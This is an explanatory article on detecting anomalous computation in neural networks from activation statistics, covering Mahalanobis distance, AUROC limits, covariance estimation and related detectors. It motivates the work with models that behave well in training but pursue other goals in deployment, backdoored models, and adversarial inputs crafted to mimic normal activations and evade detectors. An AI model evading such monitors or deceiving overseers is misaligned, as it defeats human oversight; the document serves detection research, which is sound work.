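# Detecting anomalous model computation from the distribution of activations

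## Flagging an unusual computation from a model's activations

An activation-distribution detector is a statistical model of a neural network's activations during normal behaviour. To build one, a researcher runs the network on inputs where its behaviour is trusted, records its activations (the numbers it computes while processing each input), and fits a distribution to them, often a Gaussian. A new input whose activations fall far from that distribution gets a high anomaly score, and someone can then investigate it or block the output. The technique comes from outlier detection in statistics. In AI safety, it is the simplest approach to mechanistic anomaly detection, the problem of flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons, even when the outputs themselves look normal.

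### The right output for the wrong reason

Paul Christiano described the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means extracting what a model internally represents about the world. Suppose a diamond sits in a vault, cameras point at it, and a machine-learning model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model predicts images of an undisturbed diamond. The diamond may stay where it is, or a thief may take it and tamper with the cameras, in which case the model has correctly predicted the tampered images. The predicted images are identical in both cases, so checking the output can't distinguish them.

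Christiano suggests starting from situations where the diamond looks safe and is safe, finding an explanation of why the model predicts a safe-looking diamond there, and testing whether that explanation still applies to each new input. The explanation might normally be that the image is stable because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two video frames, the image is just as stable, but now because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The usual explanation no longer applies, and testing for this doesn't require knowing in advance what kinds of tampering are possible.

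*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault story into a dataset. Each input is a short Python program in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault object, followed by three checks on the shine, hardness and printed description of its contents. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has overwritten the code behind the shine and description checks, so all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone. A separate trusted set contains only simple programs in which the checks cannot give a wrong result.

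Christiano also considered a more worrying case, in which a model behaves well in training only because good behaviour serves some other goal, and then behaves badly in deployment. ARC hopes that the good and bad behaviour would have different explanations, even though the same network produces both.

ARC wanted a mathematical account of "explanation" but acknowledged in 2022 that it did not have an adequate one. Even with such an account, an unusual computation would not necessarily be harmful. For example, if nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted situations, the method may flag a clever new defence against a robber along with the tampering, because both are unusual reasons for the diamond to look safe.

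### Activations in place of reasons

Activation-distribution detectors avoid the missing definition by measuring activations instead. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer, for one input and one token position. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream after layer 16 therefore contains what the first sixteen layers added. Most detectors in this literature take their activations from the residual stream.

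We can then test whether an activation could have come from the same distribution as the trusted activations, instead of asking whether the output arose for the same reason as the trusted ones. This test needs only data and standard statistics, but whether its result tells us anything about the reason for the output is an empirical matter. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) states the link as a hypothesis that anomalous examples produce network behaviour that is a statistical outlier relative to normal behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) points out that a wide family of methods relies on the same assumption. When the assumption fails, these methods can miss anomalous examples or flag normal ones.

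An unusual input can cause a false alarm even when the model handles it normally, because the activations shift with the subject matter while the mechanism stays the same. The research group EleutherAI saw this shift when it trained detectors on easy questions about whether a city's population exceeds some number, then tested them on hard questions, which were about smaller cities. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that at layer 16, normal answers to hard questions were far from the trusted data along one of the main directions of variation, which possibly tracked the size of the city. Anomalous answers differed from normal ones along another direction. A score that adds up deviation in all directions includes both the shift from harder questions and the shift from anomalous answers.

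*An unusual mechanism that leaves ordinary-looking activations.* The detector misses this kind of anomaly. This can happen by accident if the mechanism barely affects the observed layer, or shifts its activations by less than they already vary across the trusted data. Adversaries can also cause it deliberately. Keenan and colleagues cite work in which they craft inputs that trigger harmful behaviour while imitating normal activation patterns. The paper takes this as a reason to avoid using activations and instead measure how far trusted examples account for an output through the model's weights.

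A broader trusted set reduces false alarms, but it also widens the fitted distribution, so an anomaly is more likely to fall inside it and be missed. No choice of trusted data eliminates both false alarms and missed anomalies.

### The steps of a detector

Detectors differ in the statistics they use, but the procedure is nearly always the same.

1. **Collect trusted activations.** Run the model on the trusted inputs and store the activation $h_\ell(x)$ for each input $x$ at each chosen layer $\ell$, usually at one token position or averaged over several.
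2. **Fit a model of them.** For a Gaussian this means computing a mean and a covariance matrix per layer. Some methods fit nothing and simply keep the stored points for later comparison.
3. **Score a new input.** Compute its activation at each layer and a number $s_\ell(x)$ that grows as the activation becomes less typical. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the trusted mean in units of the trusted data's own spread, is the most common choice.
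4. **Combine the layers.** Turn the per-layer scores into one score $S(x)$, for instance by averaging them, or pick a single layer and ignore the rest.
5. **Set a threshold.** Flag the input if $S(x) > t$. One way to choose $t$ is to hold back some trusted inputs and take the value that only 5% of them exceed.

Research papers often don't set a threshold, because they can compare detectors without one, but a deployed detector needs it. The 5% false alarm rate holds only for inputs that resemble the held-back ones, so it changes when users' normal requests drift. It can also change when the model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines probes, which are classifiers that read activations, after harmless updates to the underlying model. The probes' ability to rank inputs changed little, but their false positive rate at the old threshold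 moved. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts brought the rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target on average. These probes are not distribution detectors, but thresholds on distribution detectors' scores are exposed to the same problem.

### AUROC and rare anomalies

Papers in this field report almost every result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose three anomalous inputs score 9, 6 and 3, and four normal inputs score 5, 4, 2 and 1. The anomalies at 9 and 6 score higher than all four normal inputs, and the one at 3 scores higher than two of them. The anomaly therefore has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A random score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.0. Values clearly below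 0.5 also occur, and they mean that the anomalies look more like the trusted data than the normal test inputs do.

When a detector uses several layers, its AUROC can be reported in two ways. The per-layer mean AUROC is the average of the AUROCs calculated separately from each layer's scores. The aggregated AUROC is calculated from the combined score in step 4. The two can differ substantially for the same detector.

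AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold and does not depend on how common anomalies are. For the same reasons, a high AUROC can mislead someone who plans to use a detector. For example, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs at some threshold has an AUROC of about 0.98, if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If 1 input in 1,000 is anomalous, 100,000 inputs contain 100 anomalies, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 normal inputs, which is 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. On a test set with equal numbers of anomalous and normal inputs, about 95% of its alarms would be real at the same threshold. For half the alarms to be real when 1 input in 1,000 is anomalous, with the detector still catching 90% of anomalies, the false positive rate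 would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example in which a classifier's precision drops from 0.6 to 0.33 when positives go from half of the data to a quarter, even though its error rates stay fixed. The paper recommends plotting precision directly when positives are scarce. AUROC may still be suitable for comparing detectors. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally the better measure on imbalanced data, and that it can favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more frequent.

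Users want to know how many anomalies a detector catches at a false positive rate they can tolerate, and AUROC is only a loose guide to that. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that a monitor using activations and observable signals reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one data set. But at a threshold certified to keep false positives to 5%, it caught only 64% of the cases it should have caught, well below the 80% the study had required. Five thousand false alarms may be acceptable if each triggers only an automatic second check, but probably not if each triggers a human investigation or halts a task.

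### Online and offline detection

An online detector is built using only trusted data, and then scores each new input separately. An offline detector may also use the test inputs as a batch. The data is marked as trusted or new, but no labels show which of the new inputs are anomalous.

According to Johnston and colleagues, offline detection suits settings where a developer can tolerate some bad behaviour, collect examples as they arise, and make the behaviour rarer over time. Online detection is for cases where even the first occurrence matters, such as a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious damage.

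The batch helps because anomalies of the same kind may form a visible group in it, even if each alone is only mildly odd. According to EleutherAI, the offline problem is easier when a model has few anomalous modes of operation and the batch contains many examples of each. If there are more modes than examples, every anomaly could be of a new type and the batch may not help. Many test models have exactly one anomalous mode, so the advantage offline methods show on them could be smaller on other models.

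### Testing without a definition of "reasons"

In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner and colleagues argue that researchers can test methods for detecting anomalous mechanisms even if nobody can define one. A task needs only a model, a set of trusted inputs, and a set of untrusted inputs that includes both normal and anomalous cases. The experimenter designs the task so that everyone would agree which inputs are anomalous, and hides those labels from the detector.

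Backdoors make it easy to test a detector. A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an image classifier might answer "airplane" both for pictures of airplanes and for any picture with a small checkerboard pattern on it. The classifier reaches the same answer through different computations, and experimenters know which inputs contain the trigger because they added it. Keenan and colleagues explain that researchers rely on such models because they cannot reliably obtain models that spontaneously reason deceptively. The task here is to recognise a triggering input when it arrives. ARC expects it to be much harder to find out whether a model contains a backdoor without ever seeing the trigger.

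ARC also regards backdoors as more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately cares about. Quirky models come somewhat closer. These are language models fine-tuned to answer correctly when a prompt names one kind of character and to follow a faulty rule when it names another. The answer depends on the question in both cases, and the faulty rule is sometimes right, so a correct answer can come from either process. This resembles the example of the diamond and the cameras, except that here someone can check the detector's verdict.

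Jenner and colleagues' other arguments are mostly about tractability. Benchmarks are much easier to build for anomaly detection than for interpretability, where success depends partly on whether a human has understood something. Researchers can borrow methods that already exist for backdoors, adversarial examples and outliers. If theory later produces a principled definition, simple detectors will be the baselines it has to beat.

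They take seriously the main objection, which is that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor proxy for the real problem, and that this could be hard to detect. A backdoored model has been explicitly trained to behave badly, whereas the model they worry about would misbehave for the first time in deployment. Real applications may also provide extra information that a generic detector ignores, such as failed attempts at tampering. Their partial remedy is to build many benchmarks, each isolating a different difficulty, and to look for methods that do well on all of them, which makes a detector's worst result more important than its average.

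## Mahalanobis distance and the single-Gaussian model

The Mahalanobis distance is measured in units of the trusted data's spread, so a deviation of a given size increases the distance more in directions where trusted activations vary little than in directions where they vary widely. Computing the distance requires only the mean and covariance matrix of the trusted activations, and these also define a Gaussian distribution.

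### The distance and its Gaussian

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the trusted activations at one layer, each a vector of $p$ numbers. Their mean and covariance matrix are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top .$$

The diagonal of $S$ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new activation $x$ is

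$$d^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Most papers use $d^2$ as the anomaly score. Taking the square root would not change the ranking of the inputs, so it would not change the AUROC.

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the correlation between them is 0.9. When one coordinate is high, the other usually is too. The points $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$. But here

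$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

so $d^2(1,1) = (2-1.8)/0.19 = 1.05$, while $d^2(1,-1) = (2+1.8)/0.19 = 20$. If the trusted data is Gaussian, about 59% of it lies farther out than $(1,1)$, but only about 1 activation in 22,000 lies farther out than $(1,-1)$. Neither coordinate of $(1,-1)$ is unusual by itself, and a detector that checked each coordinate separately would give both points the same score.

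The eigenvectors of $S$, also known as principal components, are perpendicular directions along which the trusted activations are uncorrelated. If $\lambda_i$ is the trusted variance along direction $i$, and $l_i$ is how far $x$ deviates from the mean along it, then

$$d^2(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

In the example, the variance is 1.9 in the direction $(1,1)$ and 0.1 in the direction $(1,-1)$. Both points have a squared deviation of 2, so their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2/1.9$ and $2/0.1$.

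Dividing each $l_i$ by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ gives coordinates in which the trusted data has variance 1 in every direction. This step, called whitening, is equivalent up to a rotation to computing $z = S^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$. Since $d^2(x)=\lVert z\rVert^2$, the Mahalanobis distance is the Euclidean distance from the mean after whitening.

It is also a measure of how improbable an activation is under a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, because

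$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}d^2(x) + \tfrac{p}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det S .$$

The last two terms are the same for every input, so ranking inputs by $d^2$ is the same as ranking them by how unlikely they are under the fitted Gaussian.

In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used this equivalence to find which layers of a language model respond unusually to odd sentences. They fitted one Gaussian to the token activations at each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and scored each sentence by summing the negative log-likelihoods of its tokens. With the best model and layer, the unacceptable sentence in a pair scored higher than the acceptable one 83% of the time. They chose a Gaussian because it makes the fewest assumptions for a given mean and covariance, but acknowledged evidence that activations are sometimes not Gaussian. Gaussian mixtures and other alternatives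 did not significantly improve the results.

The same experiments show two ways a good density model can misjudge which sentences are anomalous. At lower layers, rare words lay at the edge of the distribution, so they received high anomaly scores even in normal sentences. Sentences that were merely implausible, such as one in which a customer serves a waitress, did not score higher than their plausible counterparts at any intermediate layer. Yet the models' final word predictions distinguished the two about as well as they did for other kinds of anomaly.

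The distance does not require Gaussian data. If $S$ is invertible, the average of $d^2$ over the trusted examples is exactly $p$, whatever their distribution. The Gaussian assumption matters when converting a distance into a probability, as with the 1 in 22,000 above, and when predicting how well the score will separate two groups.

### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix in $p$ dimensions has $p(p+1)/2$ separate entries. The residual stream of Mistral 7B, an open language model, has 4,096 dimensions, so its covariance matrix has about 8.4 million. With 1,000 trusted examples, the deviations from the mean span at most 999 dimensions. The measured variance is exactly zero in the other 3,097 or more, so $S$ has no inverse and the formula for $d^2$ cannot be applied without modification.

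One remedy is the pseudo-inverse, which uses $1/\lambda_i$ where the variance $\lambda_i$ is positive and 0 where it is zero. Directions that never appeared in the trusted data then contribute nothing to the score. The score would therefore miss an anomalous mechanism that writes to a completely new direction, even though activity there might be the clearest sign of unfamiliar computation.

The other common remedy is a ridge term, which adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance in every direction. The weight on a squared deviation becomes $1/(\lambda_i+\epsilon)$, which is largest, at $1/\epsilon$, in directions where the trusted data had no variance. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a deviation of length 1 adds about 0.25 to the score in a direction with trusted variance 4, and 100 in a direction with none. The detector therefore reacts strongly to new directions, but ordinary new inputs also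 deviate in some of them, because 1,000 examples don't cover all normal variation. Raising $\epsilon$ reduces this effect, but at very large values the score ranks inputs by their Euclidean distance from the mean, regardless of the covariance.

So two detectors called "Mahalanobis" can weight the same deviation in opposite ways. Which one works better depends on whether the anomaly lies inside or outside the directions the trusted data covered, which is hard to know in advance.

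With too few trusted examples, their distances are also useless for setting a threshold. If there are no more examples than dimensions and no redundancy among them, the pseudo-inverse gives every trusted example the same squared distance, $n-1$. Even when $n$ exceeds $p$, new normal inputs tend to be farther from the mean than the examples used in the fit, because the mean and covariance were fitted to those examples. For Gaussian data, the average $d^2$ is roughly $p\,n/(n-p)$ for a new normal input, compared with $p$ for the examples in the fit. The new inputs' average is therefore about twice as high when there are twice as many examples as dimensions, and about 11% higher when there are ten times as many. The researcher has to set the threshold using trusted inputs that were kept out of the fit.

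The amount of data needed depends on the task. Li and colleagues varied the fitting set from 10 to 10,000 sentences and found that accuracy stopped improving at around 1,000. Their sentences averaged 15 tokens, and each token supplied one activation, so 1,000 sentences gave about 15,000 activations, or 20 for each of the 768 dimensions. However, tokens from the same sentence are related, so they carry less information than the same number of independent examples. A detector that takes one activation per prompt would need about 80,000 prompts to reach the same ratio in 4,096 dimensions.

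### The cost of not knowing the direction

A detector fitted only to trusted data has no information about which way an anomaly will move the activations, so it adds up deviations in all directions. Most of that sum is ordinary variation, which makes anomalies harder to detect, and we can calculate the size of this effect for a simple case.

Suppose that trusted activations are exactly Gaussian, with a known mean and covariance. After whitening, the $p$ coordinates of a normal input are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The score $d^2$ is the sum of their squares. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so $d^2$ has mean $p$ and variance $2p$.

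Suppose the anomalous mechanism adds a fixed vector to the activation, and let $m$ be its squared Mahalanobis length, so that $\sqrt{m}$ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. We can rotate the whitened coordinates so that the shift changes only the first one, from $z_1$ to $z_1+\sqrt{m}$. Its square becomes $z_1^2 + 2\sqrt{m}\,z_1 + m$, which has mean $1+m$ and variance $2+4m$. For anomalous inputs, $d^2$ therefore has mean $p+m$ and variance $2p+4m$.

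The difference in $d^2$ between a random anomalous input and a random normal one has mean $m$ and variance $4p+4m$, and for large $p$ it is close to Gaussian. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{4p+4m}}\right).$$

A detector that knew the direction of the shift could look at the first coordinate alone. There, the difference between an anomalous and a normal input has mean $\sqrt{m}$ and variance 2, so the AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt{m/2})$. For $p=4096$ the two formulas give:

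| Shift in standard deviations | $m$ | AUROC of $d^2$ | AUROC with known direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.58 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.78 | above 0.9999 |
| 14 | 200 | 0.94 | above 0.9999 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.999 | above 0.9999 |

At a shift of ten standard deviations, the Mahalanobis distance ranks more than one pair in five wrongly, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A detector given the direction of the shift would almost never rank a pair wrongly at that distance, and would reach 0.78 with a shift of only about 1.1 standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance has a lower AUROC because it is not specialized to one direction. It works equally well for shifts of the same length in any direction.

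We can check the formula against a simulation by Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (OOD means out-of-distribution). They drew normal points from two clusters in 1,024 dimensions, which differed only in the first coordinate, and placed the anomalies eight standard deviations beyond the nearest cluster centre in that coordinate. The first coordinate alone clearly separated the anomalies from the normal points, but the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre had an AUROC of 0.831 because the 1,023 uninformative coordinates hid most of the difference. The formula predicts 0.834 for $p=1024$ and $m=64$.

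The calculation so far assumes that normal test inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted data. Suppose instead that they have also shifted, with a squared length $m_n$, while the anomalies have shifted by $m_a$. The AUROC becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_a-m_n}{\sqrt{4p+4m_a+4m_n}}\right).$$

If the shifts are equally long, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, whatever their directions. An anomaly with $m_a=400$, which the distance detected almost perfectly before, is now detected no better than chance. The two groups may be far apart in activation space, but $d^2$ measures only their distance from the trusted mean, which is the same for both. If the normal inputs have shifted farther than the anomalous ones, the AUROC falls below 0.5. With $m_a=100$ and $m_n=200$ in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.23.

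A shift shared by anomalous and normal test inputs harms detection less. If all test questions are harder than the trusted ones, and the anomaly shifts activations in a direction orthogonal to the effect of difficulty, the anomalous inputs are still farther from the trusted mean on average than the normal test inputs. With $m=100$ for each effect, the AUROC only drops from 0.780 to about 0.775. Detection suffers more when the anomaly partly cancels the shared shift, or when difficulty varies between inputs and so adds noise to the score.

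These formulas assume a perfectly known covariance, a fixed anomalous shift, and the same spread for anomalous and trusted activations. A difference in spread can affect detection more than a shift. If anomalous activations have the same mean as trusted ones but 10% more variance in each of 4,096 whitened directions, their average $d^2$ is 410 higher and the AUROC is about 0.999. If they have less variance than trusted ones, the AUROC falls below 0.5.

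The Gaussian assumption also understates how much $d^2$ varies among normal inputs. For a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of $d^2$ is only about 90, or 2% of its mean. If the overall scale of the deviations differs between inputs, so that their squared length varies by a further 10%, the standard deviation of $d^2$ grows to about 420 and the AUROC at $m=400$ drops from 0.999 to about 0.75. The table is therefore closer to a best case for a pure shift than to a forecast for a real model.

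### Trusted data with several classes

A single Gaussian fits badly when the trusted activations form clusters. Suppose they lie near $-1$ and $+1$ in one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.25 around each. The overall mean is 0, so an anomaly at 0 gets the lowest possible score, although no trusted activation is near it.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, addressed this for image classifiers by computing a separate mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$. They kept one covariance matrix $S_w$, which pools the deviations of all training examples from their own class mean, and used the distance to the nearest class as the score:

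$$\min_c\, (x-\mu_c)^\top S_w^{-1}(x-\mu_c).$$

In the example, the point at 0 is now four standard deviations from the nearest mean and gets a score of 16.

Their argument for the shared covariance starts from the softmax, the last step of a standard classifier, which turns weighted sums of activations into class probabilities. If each class's activations were Gaussian and all classes had the same covariance, the correct class probabilities would have exactly the softmax form. They infer that a trained classifier's activations might follow such Gaussians. This is suggestive but not a proof, since many other distributions could also lead to a good softmax classifier.

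Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set as anomalies. The Mahalanobis distance at the final layer reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the classifier's confidence. The AUROC rose to 0.99 when they combined several layers and nudged each input towards its nearest class before scoring it. They set the layer weights by training a classifier on validation samples, so the 0.99 comes from a more elaborate detector than one fitted to trusted activations alone. They report that the method keeps its performance when they tune it on training samples only.

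Kamoi and Kobayashi argued in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) that this explanation of the method's success was mistaken. Classifiers mostly separate classes by angle, so each class's activations should spread out from the origin in a different direction, which is incompatible with a shared covariance. If the score worked anyway, it might depend on information unrelated to the classes.

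They tested this on CIFAR-10 and SVHN by computing $d^2$ from only some of the 512 principal components of the final layer. The first nine components explained about 70% of the variance and gave 94.1% classification accuracy, the same as all 512. The other 503 gave only 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. But those 503 were better at detecting anomalies, with an AUROC of 0.94, the same as all 512, compared with 0.88 for the first nine. Anomalous images varied more than normal ones even in these 503 directions, where normal images hardly varied and which the classifier barely needed. $d^2$ divides by the trusted variance in each direction, which makes these small excesses matter. Ordinary distance doesn't, and its AUROC was only 0.89.

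Kamoi and Kobayashi then dropped the classes and fitted a single Gaussian to all training activations. This version also scored 0.94 and was competitive with the class-based one in most of their other experiments. The result is encouraging for language models without natural classes, but the experiments used image classifiers, and most of the anomalies looked nothing like the training images.

The conclusion changes when the anomalies resemble the training data more closely. Ren and colleagues used the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset as the trusted data and CIFAR-10 images as the anomalies. A single Gaussian had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance, and the class-based distance had 0.75. The components with the most variance were the informative ones in this case. Keeping only the first 76 raised the AUROC to 0.80, and removing the leading components lowered it.

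Computing the distance from only some of the principal components recovers the performance lost in the calculation above, provided that the anomaly lies in the components kept. For a shift with $m=100$ that lies entirely within 400 of the 4,096 directions, keeping only those 400 raises the AUROC from 0.78 to about 0.99. If the shift lies entirely outside the directions kept, the AUROC is 0.5. High-variance components worked best for one kind of image anomaly and low-variance components for another, so we can't choose which to keep from the trusted data alone. An unusual mechanism in a language model could plausibly resemble either case. The inputs may look like the trusted ones, as CIFAR-10 images roughly resemble CIFAR-100 images, while the mechanism changes the activations in directions that normally vary little.

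### Subtracting a background

Ren and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the noise from uninformative directions without having to choose which ones to keep. Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance under a background Gaussian, fitted to all the trusted data without regard to class:

$$\min_c\, \left[d_c^2(x) - d_0^2(x)\right].$$

Here $d_c^2$ is the distance to class $c$ with the shared covariance, and $d_0^2$ is the distance under the background Gaussian. In directions where the classes don't differ, the class Gaussians and the background are nearly the same, so their contributions to the two distances cancel. Where the classes differ, the background is wider, so the subtraction removes much less. The relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1.0 in the simulation with 1,024 dimensions, and from 0.75 to 0.81 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

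The relative distance was also more stable over training. On a task with DNA sequences from bacteria, the ordinary distance's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53 as training continued, even though the classifier became more accurate. The relative distance's AUROC rose to 0.69. Its advantage mostly disappeared after Ren and colleagues fine-tuned large pretrained models on the trusted data. When they used the language model BERT to detect user requests outside a known set of intents, the relative distance scored 0.92 and the ordinary distance 0.75 before fine-tuning, compared with 0.976 and 0.979 afterwards. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes many of the uninformative features.

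The cancellation can hide some anomalies. If an anomaly moves activations only in directions where the classes don't differ, both distances grow by about the same amount and the relative score hardly changes. The detector in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment relied on these directions. The method also needs at least two classes, because with only one the two Gaussians coincide and the score is always zero.

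*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) introduced a version for data without classes, the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance. It replaces the background with a Gaussian that has the same mean and the same variance in each coordinate, but no correlations:

$$(x-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(x-\mu) \;-\; (x-\mu)^\top S_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

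where $S_{\text{diag}}$ is $S$ with all off-diagonal entries set to zero. In the paper's test on harmful requests to language models, this score had a higher AUROC than the ordinary distance at every layer and model size.

The score is high when an activation breaks the usual correlations between coordinates, and it discounts deviations that the individual coordinates already account for. In the two-dimensional example from the start, the second term is 2 for both points, so $(1,-1)$ scores 18 and $(1,1)$ scores $-0.95$. A possible weakness is that an anomaly that exaggerates a normal pattern without breaking it can look more normal than the trusted data. For example, the point $(3,3)$ has an ordinary $d^2$ of 9.5, which only about 1 in 110 trusted activations would exceed, but its simplified relative score is $-8.5$, lower than that of $(1,1)$. Rotating the activation space also changes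 $S_{\text{diag}}$, though not the Mahalanobis distance, so the result depends partly on how the network lays out its features across coordinates.

### Activation length

Vectors from a high-dimensional Gaussian nearly all have about the same length. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the final-layer activations of many image classifiers vary much more in length than this. In the classifier SwinV2-B, average length differed strongly between classes, and the lengths within each class had heavy tails. Longer activations got larger Mahalanobis distances whether or not the image was anomalous, so anomalous images with short activations passed as normal. Black or single-colour images are an example, since they often produce little activation anywhere in the network.

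The remedy is to divide every activation by its length, $x/\lVert x\rVert$, before computing the means and covariance and again before scoring a new input, so that only the activation's direction matters. Müller and Hein tested this on 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with five sets of anomalous images. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal images, normalisation reduced the average share of anomalies missed from 42.5% to 34.9%. For SwinV2-B on one cleaned test set, the miss rate fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. SwinV2-B had also failed on 10 of 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, but it failed on none with normalisation.

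Normalisation made three of the 44 classifiers worse. Two of them came from a training recipe that already produces activations of fairly even length, so there was little to correct. This supports the explanation that uneven length was the problem in the others. It also suggests checking the lengths of trusted activations before normalising, since the normalised score cannot detect an anomalous mechanism that changes only an activation's length.

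Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, extended the normalised distance by using the distances to all classes instead of only the nearest. A normal image tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot from class to class. Anomalous images tend to be fairly far from every class, and their distances vary less. As an anomaly score, with $d_c^2$ computed from normalised activations, their formula is

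$$\min_c d_c^2(x) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\!\left[d_c^2(x)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the variance term. Averaged over three ImageNet classifiers and five sets of anomalies, it raised the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.886. The variance by itself reached only 0.60, so it is useful as a correction but not as a detector. The improvement was smallest for the classifier with fewer activation dimensions than classes, which fits the theory behind the method, since the class means then have too little room to be equally far apart.

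MahaVar requires class labels, and Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ on a validation set that included anomalous images. A detector with a single Gaussian computes only one distance per input, so it has no variance between classes to add.

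## Local outlier factor, learned densities and scores that use the test batch

A single Gaussian fits badly when trusted activations form clusters of different density or lie along a curve. Most alternatives either compare a new input with nearby trusted ones or train a network to describe the trusted activations. Offline detectors can instead keep the Gaussian and use the test batch to find the direction in which anomalies lie.

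### Local outlier factor

*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) introduced the local outlier factor for data whose clusters differ in density. The score compares the density of trusted points around an input with the density around that input's neighbours. It needs a distance $d$ and a number of neighbours $k$.

1. The k-distance of a trusted point $o$, written $d_k(o)$, is the distance from $o$ to its $k$-th nearest trusted neighbour.
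2. The reachability distance from a point $p$ to $o$ is $\max\{d_k(o),\, d(p,o)\}$. It equals the ordinary distance unless $p$ is very close to $o$, in which case $d_k(o)$ replaces it. This smooths out random variation in small distances.
3. The local reachability density of $p$, $\mathrm{lrd}(p)$, is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from $p$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours.
4. The local outlier factor is the average density of those neighbours divided by the density of $p$:

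$$\mathrm{LOF}(p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\frac{\mathrm{lrd}(o)}{\mathrm{lrd}(p)} .$$

Suppose the trusted points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new input is 8, and $k=2$. The two nearest neighbours of 8 are 4 and 3, at distances 4 and 5. Their k-distances are 2 and 1, so the reachability distances are also 4 and 5. These average 4.5, so 8 has a density of $1/4.5$, or 0.22. The trusted point 4 has neighbours 3 and 2, at reachability distances 1 and 2, so its density is $1/1.5$, or 0.67. The trusted point 3 has the same density, because its reachability distances to 2 and 4 are 1 and 2. The local outlier factor of 8 is therefore $0.67/0.22=3$. A new input at 2.5 would have a factor of 0.83.

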